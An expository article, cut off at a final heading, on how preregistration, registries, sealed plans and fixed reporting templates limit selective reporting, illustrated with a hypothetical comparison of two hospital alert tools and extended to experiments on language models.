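# Preregistration and fixed reporting templates as limits on what a presenter can choose to show

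## What a presenter can choose, and what a template fixes

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's questions, outcomes and analyses before anyone knows the results. A reporting template is a form, checklist or table, fixed in advance, that specifies what a report must contain. Medical researchers have used both for decades, psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s, and some researchers who run experiments on AI systems now do the same. Both practices address the problem that a report can mislead without containing a false number. The presenter (the person, organisation or AI system that reports the results) usually has more figures than the report will show, and can choose among them after seeing them all. The reader has to judge or decide using only what the presenter chose.

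### Three true headlines from one set of numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to choose between two software tools that raise an alert when a patient is getting dangerously worse, and it assigns 1,000 cases to each. Tool A scores all 1,000 and misses 20 patients who go on to deteriorate. Tool B returns no score for 300 of its cases, perhaps because the records are incomplete, and misses 12 patients among the 700 it does score. Another 9 patients among the 300 unscored cases deteriorate without an alert.

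Three accurate headlines are available for Tool B.

| Headline | What the presenter counts | Tool A | Tool B | Relative difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40% fewer misses" | Misses on scored cases, as a bare count | 20 | 12 | 40% lower | 8 fewer misses |
| "14% lower miss rate" | Misses on scored cases, divided by scored cases | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 12 of 700 (1.7%) | about 14% lower | about 0.3 percentage points lower |
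| "5% more misses" | All misses, divided by assigned cases | 20 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 | 5% higher | 1 more per 1,000 |

The 40% headline depends on leaving out the denominator, the group or amount that a count is divided by to get a rate. Tool B had 300 fewer scored cases, and so fewer chances to miss someone on one, but a bare count doesn't show that. The 14% headline uses the scored cases as its denominator, which leaves the nine patients out of the calculation. The 5% headline counts everyone in the group the hospital assigned them to, whatever happened afterwards. Statisticians call this analysis by assignment, or intention-to-treat.

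The 14% figure compares Tool B on only the cases it scored with Tool A on all its cases, including the hard ones. Tool B seems to have declined the harder patients, since the miss rate was 3.0% among declined cases and 1.7% among scored ones. The figure might still be useful to a hospital that sent every unscored case straight to a nurse and wanted to know how Tool B does on the cases it accepts.

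These headlines also depend on the choice of outcome and comparison. The outcome is the quantity measured to judge success or harm, and the primary outcome is the one that decides the question. Here the outcome changes from "the tool scored the patient and missed the danger" to "the patient deteriorated and nobody got an alert". The comparison is whatever the presenter sets the result against. Here it is Tool A, but Tool B's maker could have used last year's figures from a ward with no tool, which might have made Tool B look very good.

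The last two columns also matter, because the same result can sound different as a relative difference than as an absolute one. A relative difference expresses the gap as a share of the other group's figure, while an absolute difference is a plain subtraction. "5% more misses" sounds worse than one extra patient in a thousand. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, recommends giving both whenever the primary outcome is yes-or-no, partly because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. The absolute figure depends on how common the event was to begin with, so it carries over less well from one population to another.

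### Chance, and the rule for deciding

None of the three headlines shows how easily chance could have produced the gap, which researchers usually assess with a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, American Statistical Association, 2016) informally defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model is that the two tools miss patients at the same underlying rate, a standard approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.87 for 21 against 20 per 1,000 assigned, and about 0.67 for the rates among scored cases. Wrongly treating the 12 and the 20 as both out of 1,000 would still give about 0.15. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and all three values are well above that.

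A confidence interval gives more information. For the assigned cases, the 95% interval for Tool B's difference from Tool A runs from about 11 fewer misses per 1,000 to about 13 more. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that such an interval contains the effect sizes that would each give a p-value above 0.05 if tested. Over many valid uses of the method, 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true value on average, but 95% is not the probability that this particular interval does.

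Greenland and colleagues point out that both measures assume nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If someone did, a small p-value may be small only because the presenter picked it for being small. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) likewise note that a p-value below 0.05 means something very different when it comes from one of 20, 200 or 2,000 tests than when it comes from the only test anyone ran. If there is no real effect anywhere, 20 independent tests still have about a 64% chance of yielding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and then reporting that one, is called p-hacking. It does not require bad faith; Nosek and colleagues describe researchers who misremember their original question as closer to what they ended up finding.

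Even an alert reader may fail to correct for this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training, including the belief that a significant result must be a large one. A reader who understands p-values perfectly still cannot adjust for analyses that the presenter never mentioned.

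A decision rule, written in advance, fixes the remaining step, from estimate to conclusion. The hospital might write: "Replace Tool A only if Tool B misses fewer patients per 1,000 assigned, and the whole 95% interval lies on the side of fewer misses." Under that rule it keeps Tool A, whichever headline it is shown. A rule with only a statistical threshold would be a poor one, though. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against basing policy decisions on whether a p-value passes a cut-off, and a sensible hospital would also write down how large an improvement must be to justify switching.

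### What each device binds

Preregistration, as Nosek and colleagues define it, commits the presenter to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes, usually through a plan posted to an independent registry. If Tool B's maker had registered "missed patients per 1,000 assigned" as its primary outcome, anyone could have compared the 40% headline with the plan and seen that the measure had changed. But a registered plan can still be a bad one. A maker that knows its tool declines hard cases can register "misses per scored case" and then report exactly that. Nosek and colleagues give a cruder example, a plan to try one exclusion rule after another and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05. They note that such a plan is easy to detect and that its p-values are worthless.

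Preregistration also leaves presenters free to choose which results their narrative emphasizes. In another illustration from Nosek and colleagues, a researcher reports every preregistered outcome and labels everything correctly, but builds her narrative around the more interesting results. Nosek and colleagues think it would be unwise to forbid this, because interpretation helps develop theory. They ask for enough openness that other people can interpret the same numbers differently.

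A reporting checklist fixes what a presenter must disclose. The current version of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the checklist for randomised trials in medicine, has 30 items. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest no rigid structure and write that authors should address the items "somewhere in the article". A similar checklist for the alert tools would require the presenter to disclose the 300 declined cases. It would constrain the title, the first paragraph and the press release much less, and a hurried reader may read nothing else.

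A mandated table fixes which cells the presenter must fill. *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes how ClinicalTrials.gov, the United States government's public registry of trials, collects results in tables with comparison groups as columns and reported data as rows. Such a table limits the presenter more than the other devices do, because everyone can see an empty cell. If the form for alert tools has a row for "missed patients, all assigned cases", the presenter can do little to avoid showing 21 and 20 side by side. If the row is instead for "missed patients, scored cases", the presenter correctly enters 12 of 700, and the table has no cell for the other nine patients.

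Preregistration and fixed templates overlap in practice, because many researchers preregister by filling in a form with prewritten questions. In *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, Mellor, Corker and Whaley distinguish such a form from a checklist like CONSORT because researchers complete it before the study and its questions fit one kind of study design.

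### How the devices came into use

Reporting checklists are the oldest of these in their modern form. In 1994, two separate groups drew up proposals for reporting randomised trials. These led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996, which was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The checklists responded to a complaint that readers of published trials often could not tell what the investigators had done.

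Trial registries were created in response to a different complaint, that entire trials went unreported. According to the *History, Policies, and Laws* page of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US Congress passed a law requiring trial registration in 1997, and the National Institutes of Health opened the registry in 2000. But registries still held only a small proportion of trials in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published its statement *Clinical Trial Registration*. In it, the 11 member journals announced that they would consider a trial that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 only if its investigators had registered it by the time enrolment began. Researchers and drug companies highly value publication in leading journals, so this policy gave them a stronger incentive to register trials than the earlier arrangements had.

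The editors argued mostly about concealed trials, but the registry entry they demanded also had to state the comparison, the hypothesis and the definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes. The rule therefore covered what a trial had set out to measure as well as whether it existed. In the follow-up, *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) adopted a standard set of 20 fields, and the one for the primary outcome had to include the time of measurement ("blood pressure at 12 months"). They also reported that some pharmaceutical companies had filled in the drug name field with "investigational drug", which was useless to anyone searching for that drug.

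Another US law, in 2007, required results to be submitted for certain trials and set penalties for not doing so. The results database opened to the public in September 2008, according to the registry's *Background* page.

Psychology adopted preregistration later, after a crisis in the field. Live Science's *Psychologists Have a Plan to Fix the Broken Science of Psychology* dates the crisis to 2011, when famous experiments failed to replicate and the field's standard methods proved loose enough to support almost any claim. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science* credits a 2012 paper by E. J. Wagenmakers and colleagues with making the theoretical case for preregistration. Nosek and colleagues counted more than 7,000 registrations on the Open Science Framework, a general-purpose research platform, in 2017. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration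 for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports more than 100,000 by 2026.

Vaccaro is concerned with experiments in which language models take the place of human participants. Recruiting people takes time and money, which limits how many versions of an experiment anyone can try. With a language model, another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a previously seen number, varying factors such as the model family, the instructions, the question and the handling of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring in three different models and presented the agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that covers exact model versions, word-for-word prompts and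 a history of the pilot tests.

Other AI researchers have begun to take similar steps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI evaluations, includes a question on whether the developers publicly preregistered their design before building the evaluation. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that generates and revises personalised content, fixed its dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run and kept its failed attempts on record. People still do the reporting in these cases, but AI agents that run an analysis and write up the results face the same choices about what to show.

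### Where the choice goes

When a template takes a choice away from the presenter, that choice may pass to the template author, the person or group that decides which fields the template has and how to define them. In the invented example, somebody has to decide whether the row is labeled "assigned" or "scored", and that decision determines whether Tool B looks better or worse than Tool A.

Real templates also depend on people's decisions, even when the process is fairly open. For the 2025 version of CONSORT, 317 people answered the first round of a survey on possible changes, 30 invited experts discussed the results over two days, and an executive group settled the wording. Hopewell and colleagues mention that the meeting had no formal threshold for agreement.

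Someone who writes a template before the results exist, and for every presenter at once, cannot pick the denominator that happens to flatter one particular study. That removes the kind of selection that makes p-values meaningless, but the writer can still foresee which kinds of tools a denominator will favor. If Tool B's maker sat on the committee that designed the form, it would already know that "scored cases" suits any tool that declines many patients. The advantage would then appear in every report that used the form, and each report would comply fully with the rules.

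## Writing the plan: outcomes, comparisons, denominators and the decision rule

The hospital comparing two alert tools could settle the dispute over denominators by writing down which one it will use before it assigns any cases. Most of a good plan consists of decisions like this, but a plan can look complete and still leave several of them open. Suppose the hospital writes, "We will compare Tool A and Tool B on missed deteriorations, and adopt Tool B if it does at least as well." Without departing from this plan, Tool B's maker can report that Tool B had 40% fewer misses, and Tool A's maker can report that Tool B had 5% more.

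Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* that a plan should be specific (detailed about every phase of the study), precise (open to only one reading) and exhaustive (explicit that the researchers will do nothing else). Their example is a plan to use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, a questionnaire. Researchers who wrote only that could still drop some of the items, or combine the answers in whichever way gave the most favorable result. To rule this out, they would have to write down how they will score the items, what they will do about missing or impossible answers, and that they will use no other procedure.

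### Defining what to estimate

Drug regulators define a trial's outcome and denominator precisely by starting from the question the trial should answer. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline that regulators and drug companies developed together, recommends defining an estimand before designing the trial. An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate.

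An estimand has five attributes. For the alert tools, the treatments are Tool A and Tool B, and the population is the patients on the wards where the hospital would use them. The variable, which staff record for each patient, is whether the patient deteriorated without an alert. The population-level summary is the difference between the tools in the proportion of patients who did. The fifth attribute is the handling of intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. In a drug trial, a patient might stop taking the drug, add another one, or die. In the hospital's comparison, the obvious intercurrent event is Tool B returning no score.

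The FDA guideline describes five strategies for such events. Each corresponds to a different question, and the answers for Tool B are far apart.

| Strategy | The hospital's question | Tool B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many patients deteriorate without an alert, scored or not? | 21 of 1,000 |
| Composite | In how many cases does the tool either return no score or miss a patient? | 312 of 1,000 |
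| Hypothetical | How many patients would the tool miss if it could score every case? | Somewhere from 12 to 21 of 1,000 |
| While on treatment | How many patients does the tool miss while it is returning scores? | 12 of 700, if the other 300 never had a score |
| Principal stratum | How do the tools compare on cases that Tool B is able to score? | 12 of 700, against an unknown figure for Tool A |

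Tool A scored every case, so its result is 20 of 1,000 on both of the first two questions. Tool B is slightly worse on the first and more than fifteen times worse on the second. A hospital that sends unscored cases to a nurse might reasonably care little about the composite figure, while one with no spare nurses might care a great deal.

The principal stratum is the easiest strategy to get wrong. To find Tool A's figure, the hospital would have to run Tool B silently on Tool A's cases and see which ones Tool B could score. The FDA guideline warns against comparing only the patients who happened to experience an event, or only those who happened not to, because the two groups may then contain different kinds of patients. The headline figure of a 14% lower miss rate comes from this kind of comparison.

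Intercurrent events differ from missing data. If Tool B returns no score and the patient deteriorates, the hospital knows what happened and has to decide how to count it. If a patient moves to another hospital and nobody can trace the outcome, the hospital is missing data it wanted. The guideline also recommends reporting a companion figure for each intercurrent event that the main analysis ignores. Here that would be the share of cases without a score, which was 30% for Tool B and zero for Tool A.

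### Filling in the fields

With the estimand settled, the hospital can replace its one-sentence plan with something much harder to reinterpret.

| Field | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: measure | Missed deteriorations | Transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death with no earlier alert from the assigned tool; a case without a score counts as a case without an alert |
| Outcome: metric | Not stated | Yes or no for each case |
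| Outcome: aggregation | "Does at least as well" | Percentage of cases with a "yes" |
| Outcome: time point | Not stated | Within 48 hours of assignment |
| Population and denominator | Not stated | Every case assigned to the tool, on all adult wards |
| Comparison | Tool A | Tool A on the same wards in the same weeks; Tool B's percentage minus Tool A's |
| Exclusions | Not stated | None |
| Missing data | Not stated | An untraceable outcome counts as a miss for Tool B and as no miss for Tool A |
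| Stopping rule | Not stated | Stop at 1,000 cases per tool; nobody compares the tools before then |
| Test | Not stated | 95% confidence interval for a difference between two proportions, normal approximation |
| Decision rule | Adopt Tool B if it does at least as well | Adopt Tool B only if the upper limit of that interval is below 0.5 percentage points |

The outcome needs four rows because a presenter can change each part separately. If the hospital leaves open which of the three events counts as deterioration, whether the window is 24, 48 or 72 hours, and whether to count patients or events, it has 18 outcomes to choose from (3 × 3 × 2).

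Exclusions can change the denominator indirectly. A maker that agreed to count all assigned cases could still ask the hospital to exclude "cases with incomplete records", which might remove most of the 300 that Tool B couldn't score. The missing-data rule in the table is deliberately strict toward Tool B. The hospital could choose a more lenient rule, as long as it does so before anyone knows which tool has more untraceable patients.

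Under the FDA guideline, the plan should describe the analysis in enough detail for a third party to replicate it precisely. This detail also protects the presenter. The blog Data Colada gives the example of a researcher whose data need an unusual transformation. Readers might suspect p-hacking even though the analysis is correct, but one sentence about the transformation in the plan removes that suspicion.

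### What an open field costs

Suppose the two tools are equally good, and the presenter tests several outcomes, each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of finding no significant difference, so the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 23% for 5 tests, 60% for the 18 outcomes above, and 64% for 20 tests, as given earlier.

A maker that wants only false positives favoring its own tool is somewhat less likely to get one. Half of false positives favor the other tool, so the chance is 2.5% per test, and the chance of at least one is about 12% in 5 tests and 40% in 20.

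The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which the textbook chapter *Good and bad research practices* acknowledges is a simplification when it graphs the same calculation. Outcomes measured on the same patients overlap, as do repeated tests on accumulating data, and this overlap lowers the chance of a false positive. If the hospital tested after each fifth of its cases and stopped at the first significant result, that chance would be about 14%, compared with 23% for five independent tests. The plan needs a stopping rule because 14% is still nearly three times the advertised 5%.

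A presenter who discloses all the tests can correct for how many there were. The simplest way is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the threshold for each is 0.25% instead of 5%.

### Applying the decision rule

The precise plan uses what statisticians call a non-inferiority rule, which allows Tool B to be slightly worse. This makes sense if the hospital has another reason to want Tool B, such as a lower price, and is willing to accept up to five extra missed patients per 1,000.

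Tool B's miss rate was 2.1% of assigned cases and Tool A's was 2.0%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.021 × 0.979/1,000 + 0.020 × 0.980/1,000), or about 0.63 points. The upper 95% limit is 0.1 + 1.96 × 0.63, or about 1.3 points. That is above 0.5 points, so Tool B fails and the hospital keeps Tool A.

This result depends on the definition of a miss. If the plan had the same decision rule and denominator but left "miss" undefined, Tool B's maker could count only the 12 misses on scored cases and divide them by all 1,000 assigned cases. The difference would become −0.8 points, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3, and Tool B would pass.

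Failing the rule doesn't show that Tool B is worse, because the interval also includes differences of up to 1.1 points in its favor. The trial was too small for the rule. With 1,000 cases per tool and 20 misses by Tool A, Tool B would have needed 13 misses or fewer to pass. If both tools truly missed 2% of patients, the hospital would need roughly 12,000 cases per tool to give Tool B an 80% chance of passing. If the hospital had worked this out while writing the plan, it could have run a longer trial or chosen a wider margin, but widening the margin after seeing the 1.3 would defeat its purpose.

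Analysis by assignment also needs more care under a non-inferiority rule. When people abandon the treatment they were assigned, the two groups tend to look more alike, which usually makes it harder to show that a new product is better. According to the FDA guideline, in a non-inferiority trial the same effect can make the products look equivalent for reasons unrelated to how similar they are. If ward staff switched a patient to Tool A whenever Tool B returned no score, and the hospital counted Tool A's alerts for those patients, Tool B could pass partly because of Tool A's alerts. The precise plan prevents this by counting only alerts from the assigned tool.

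### Short forms and long forms

Few researchers write a plan from scratch. Many use a form, and the popular forms differ greatly in length. AsPredicted's *Preregistration Template* has eight questions, on topics such as the hypothesis, the key outcome, the conditions, the analyses and the handling of outliers. The standard form on the Open Science Framework (OSF) has 26, including separate questions on the stopping rule, missing data and the criteria for drawing a conclusion.

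The Bakker study tested whether a detailed form produces more restrictive plans. The researchers sampled 53 plans written on the 26-question form and 53 on an OSF form with almost no guidance, and later dropped one plan whose authors had withdrawn it. Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. A choice scored 0 if the plan left it open, 1 if the plan restricted it partly, 2 if fully, and 3 if the plan also ruled out any alternative.

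The median score was 0.81 for plans written on the detailed form and 0.57 for those written on the open one. A randomly chosen plan from the detailed group would outscore one from the open group about three times in four. But the best plan in the sample averaged only 1.47, and the two coders agreed on the number of hypotheses in a plan just 14% of the time.

Strict scoring explains some of this. Every plan scored 0 on preventing a switch to another primary outcome because none explicitly ruled it out, and many authors probably thought they didn't need to. The detailed form helped most where it had a specific question. Average scores rose from 0.17 to 1.08 on the criteria for drawing a conclusion, and from 0.19 to 0.76 on missing data. The score for the stopping rule rose less, from 0.47 to 0.71, perhaps because authors could still promise "at least" a certain number of participants.

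The detailed plans, however, came from a contest with $1,000 prizes, in which staff at the Center for Open Science checked each plan for completeness. The prizes or the checking may account for part of the gap.

The same problem led to an open dispute over a larger study. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, assessed the plans for 300 studies and found that they often lacked methodological detail, and that plans written on longer templates were typically more detailed. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, replied that 85% of the OSF plans in that sample came from the prize contest, while the AsPredicted plans came from ordinary published papers. Simonsohn helped design AsPredicted and so has a stake, but the objection is sound. Van den Akker, responding for the team, conceded that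 the data don't support strong causal claims about templates, but said the paper had not made any.

Simonsohn also defends short plans because a plan is useful only if somebody reads it alongside the paper, and people seldom read long documents. The team's own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. Simonsohn found that even the AsPredicted plan with the lowest rating in the study, equivalent to 8 out of 100, fixed the hypothesis, the outcome, the two conditions, the type of analysis and a target of 130 participants. That is enough to block several common forms of p-hacking. But the plan had no rule on exclusions, and in the hospital's case such a gap could decide the result.

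Later evidence mostly favors more guidance. Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller (2025), in *Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom*, scored 103 plans written on an extensive psychology template and found them more restrictive than the 52 OSF plans from the Bakker study. The OSF plans date from 2016 or earlier, so growing experience with preregistration may explain some of the difference. Among the 103 newer plans, the 29 peer-reviewed ones were more restrictive than the other 74.

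*A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations* (2025) used a shorter list of six items: the expected pattern of results, the measures, the sample size, the exclusion criteria, the planned analyses and a time stamp. It checked plans behind articles that psychologists at institutions in German-speaking countries published in 2020. Only about half of the plans had all six items. Plans for articles in high-impact journals, or in journals with stronger transparency policies, were no more complete than the rest. Because the study checked whether each item was present, a plan could get credit for naming a measure as loosely as "missed deteriorations".

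A form's length probably matters less than whether it has a question about the choice that could change the result. Neither the AsPredicted form nor the 26-question OSF form has a separate question on the denominator. A hospital using either form would have to think to define the denominator and do so under analyses or exclusions.

### Plans for experiments on AI agents

A plan for an experiment on AI agents needs all of these fields and many more. Vaccaro lists about 30 choices that researchers could adjust after seeing results, some familiar from psychology and others new. Researchers pick a model and version, and write a prompt, where small changes in wording can shift the answers considerably. They also choose sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random each answer is, and limit the length of the model's output.

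The researcher also makes choices after the model has answered. Models sometimes refuse or reply in the wrong format, and the researcher can discard those replies, ask again or count them as a separate category. Asking again only after unwelcome answers is a small-scale form of stopping data collection when the result looks right. The researcher also chooses a parsing rule, which turns text into data. If a model estimates "somewhere between 300 and 400", one rule might record 350, another 300, and a third might discard the answer.

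Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows how much these choices can matter. It covered every combination of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430. For each combination, Vaccaro calculated an index that is near zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move toward it. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The simulated values ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

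Some of this spread is probably real, since models may well differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Either way, reporting only a few combinations because they agree would mislead a reader.

Vaccaro's proposed template has fields for the exact model version, the prompts, the access date, the sampling settings, the limits on retries and the treatment of refusals. If another language model scores the answers, the template also covers that model's version and instructions. As in the hospital's plan, researchers must name a primary outcome, a test and a decision rule. Researchers who plan to check their result across several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report the result for each one. They may adapt the design to early results if the plan includes the rule for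 doing so, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

In the most distinctive field, the history of pilot tests, researchers must disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have picked the one that produced the expected effect. Published code doesn't reveal this, because it reproduces only the final version of the experiment.

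Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration should be required precisely because experiments are so cheap. Low cost does seem to increase the temptation to keep trying new versions, but it also makes preregistration easier to evade, because researchers can run the whole experiment, keep the version that worked, and then fill in the template as if they had not yet run it. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can always lie, and relies on the disclosed pilot history and shared raw outputs to make lying riskier. The template also requires researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but this confirmation is self-reported.

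## Showing that the plan came before the results

Under the hospital's precise plan, Tool B failed because the upper limit of the interval was 1.3 percentage points and the margin was 0.5. If its maker could produce a copy of the plan with a margin of 1.5, Tool B would pass and the report would match the plan. To rule this out, a reader needs to know when the presenter fixed the plan and when they could first have seen any results. There are good methods for proving when someone fixed a plan, but it is much harder to prove that nobody had seen results by then, and most evasions exploit this.

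### Registries and Registered Reports

A public registry holds its own dated copy of the plan. The ICMJE accepts 22 registries and treats a trial as registered on time if the investigators submitted the entry on or before the day the first participant enrolled (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*). US law allows 21 days after that. Investigators can later edit nearly any part of an entry, including the trial's start date, but the World Health Organization's criteria require registries to keep a public record of the changes. A reader can therefore check whether a trial was registered on time, provided the investigators reported the start date truthfully.

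In a Registered Report, researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before the results exist, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan is sound, the editors accept the article in principle, which means they will publish it whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then run the study and submit the full article, and reviewers compare it with the approved plan.

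The journal's correspondence shows the plan's date, and the early acceptance removes much of the motive to cheat. Secretly running the study first would also be risky, because reviewers might ask for a different measure or a larger sample. Peer Community In, a platform that reviews such plans, grades them by how well the researchers can show they haven't seen the data. The top grade is for plans whose data do not exist yet, and the next is for plans that use data in a restricted archive that the researchers can show they never opened.

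### Sealing a plan

A company that doesn't want rivals to read its plan before the study is over can seal the plan, which proves its date without publishing the contents.

1. The presenter finishes the plan and saves it as a file that nobody will edit again.
2. A program computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every character. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the file is. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.
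3. The presenter sends only the hash to an outside service that records the time. A timestamp authority using the internet standard RFC 3161 returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, combines many people's hashes and anchors them in the Bitcoin blockchain, so the proof doesn't depend on one company's honesty.
4. After the study, the presenter publishes the file. Anyone can compute its hash again and check it against the timestamp. If Tool B's maker had changed 0.5 to 1.5, the two hashes would differ.

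A seal proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that the file came before the results. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, narrowed this gap by making the experiment depend on a number that nobody could know yet.

The study tested whether two language models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labeled instructions instead of ordinary prose. It had 16 pairs of slots, with one slot in each pair to get the instructions and the other the prose. Panossian compiled the plan on August 4, 2026, and sealed it with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The assignment had to come from one specific future output of the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes a signed random value every minute.

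When that value appeared, Panossian hashed it together with the hash of the sealed plan and used the first 16 bits of the result to assign the formats, one bit per pair. Altering the plan would have changed its hash, and therefore the assignment. The rules also prohibited a second draw. If the download or signature check failed, the trial would stop.

Nobody could have run the experiment with this assignment before the beacon published its value. A researcher could still have tried both formats privately beforehand and learned roughly what to expect. Panossian also acknowledges that outsiders can't prove how many times the model provider executed each request. There is little reason for suspicion here, because the hypothesis failed, passing only 19 of 108 criterion checks. One of the study's 20 significance tests did pass the threshold corrected for multiple testing, and a presenter without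 a sealed plan might have led with it.

A seal also covers only the files put into it. In *SlowLab*, a benchmark in which AI agents run simulated greenhouses, Ding and Feng (2026) locked 167 files by hash, and their software would not start if any file had changed. They also published hashes of the secret random seeds behind the test sites, adding random text (a "salt") to each seed so that nobody could find it by hashing likely numbers. But the lock left out the preregistration documents, whose hashes Ding and Feng recorded afterwards from a version they had uploaded before the run.

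### Late registration

Many trials still miss the ICMJE's deadline. According to *Globalization of clinical trials in oncology*, the share of cancer trials registered before they started rose from 9.2% in 2005 to 58% in 2021. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. They found that investigators had registered 64% on time, and that the share rose from 52% to 71% over those years. *Towards monitoring of global health research* found that investigators registered only 37% of 200 trials on time, and another 38% more than 60 days after the start.

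*Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* cites a lower rate of late registration, up to 16–18%, for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022. These figures are not strictly comparable. Malički and colleagues, for example, counted a trial as on time if its investigators registered it at any point in the month it began. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* reports that investigators never registered 5.8% of 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries approved in 2016.

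Late registrations are often months late. Blanco and colleagues examined 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Investigators had registered 146 of them late, by a median of 193 days, and a quarter of those by more than about 18 months. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rules. Only 24 of the published articles openly acknowledged the registration problem.

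*The BMJ* later added an optional question asking authors whether they had registered their trial in advance. When the trial had been registered late, 72 authors answered, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or been thinking of the 21-day US allowance.

Late registration is normally easy to spot because the registration date falls after the start date, but investigators can edit the start date. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, checked 11,908 trials from 2015 and found 235 (2.0%) whose entries first showed late registration and later showed a start date that made the registration look on time. In 158 of these, the change came after the trial had ended. They found publications for 113 of the trials. None mentioned the change, and 12 explicitly described the trial as registered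 in advance.

Some of these edits may be honest corrections. The earlier date remains in the registry's version history, but a reader who looks only at the current entry won't see it. Holst and Carlisle wrote software to download the histories, which averaged 6.5 versions per trial, with a maximum of 180.

A trial can also be registered late before anyone has seen its results. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* reports 39 COVID-19 trials that were registered late. Sixteen of them were late by 30 days or less, when there were probably few results to see. Another 11 were registered only after the study was complete, so the investigators could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the data.

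Psychology experiments and experiments on language models have no enrolment date in a public registry. If a researcher registers one after seeing the results, the evidence is in the raw data or in the logs of a survey company or model provider, and readers rarely see either.

### Several plans, and the pilot that worked

A presenter can report every date honestly and still cheat by registering several plans and citing only the one the results support. The unused plans would reveal this if someone found them. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point to two defenses in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*: AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

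Sealed plans offer much less protection. Readers can't learn anything about a plan from its hash, so a presenter could seal 20 plans, publish one and delete the rest. Panossian discloses three abandoned sealing attempts before the final one, which a reader could not have learned from the final timestamp.

Another evasion is to run many versions of an experiment privately and register the one that worked. This does limited harm if the registered study uses new participants, because a fluke in the pilot will probably not recur. The hospital's study would mostly meet this condition, since most of its next 2,000 patients haven't been admitted yet. But a language model will often give much the same answers to the same prompts, so the fluke recurs too. The researcher then really does register the plan before collecting the data, but already knows the result. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template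 are asked for the history of their pilot tests, but the registry entry wouldn't show whether they had left most of them out.

### The objection from cheap reruns

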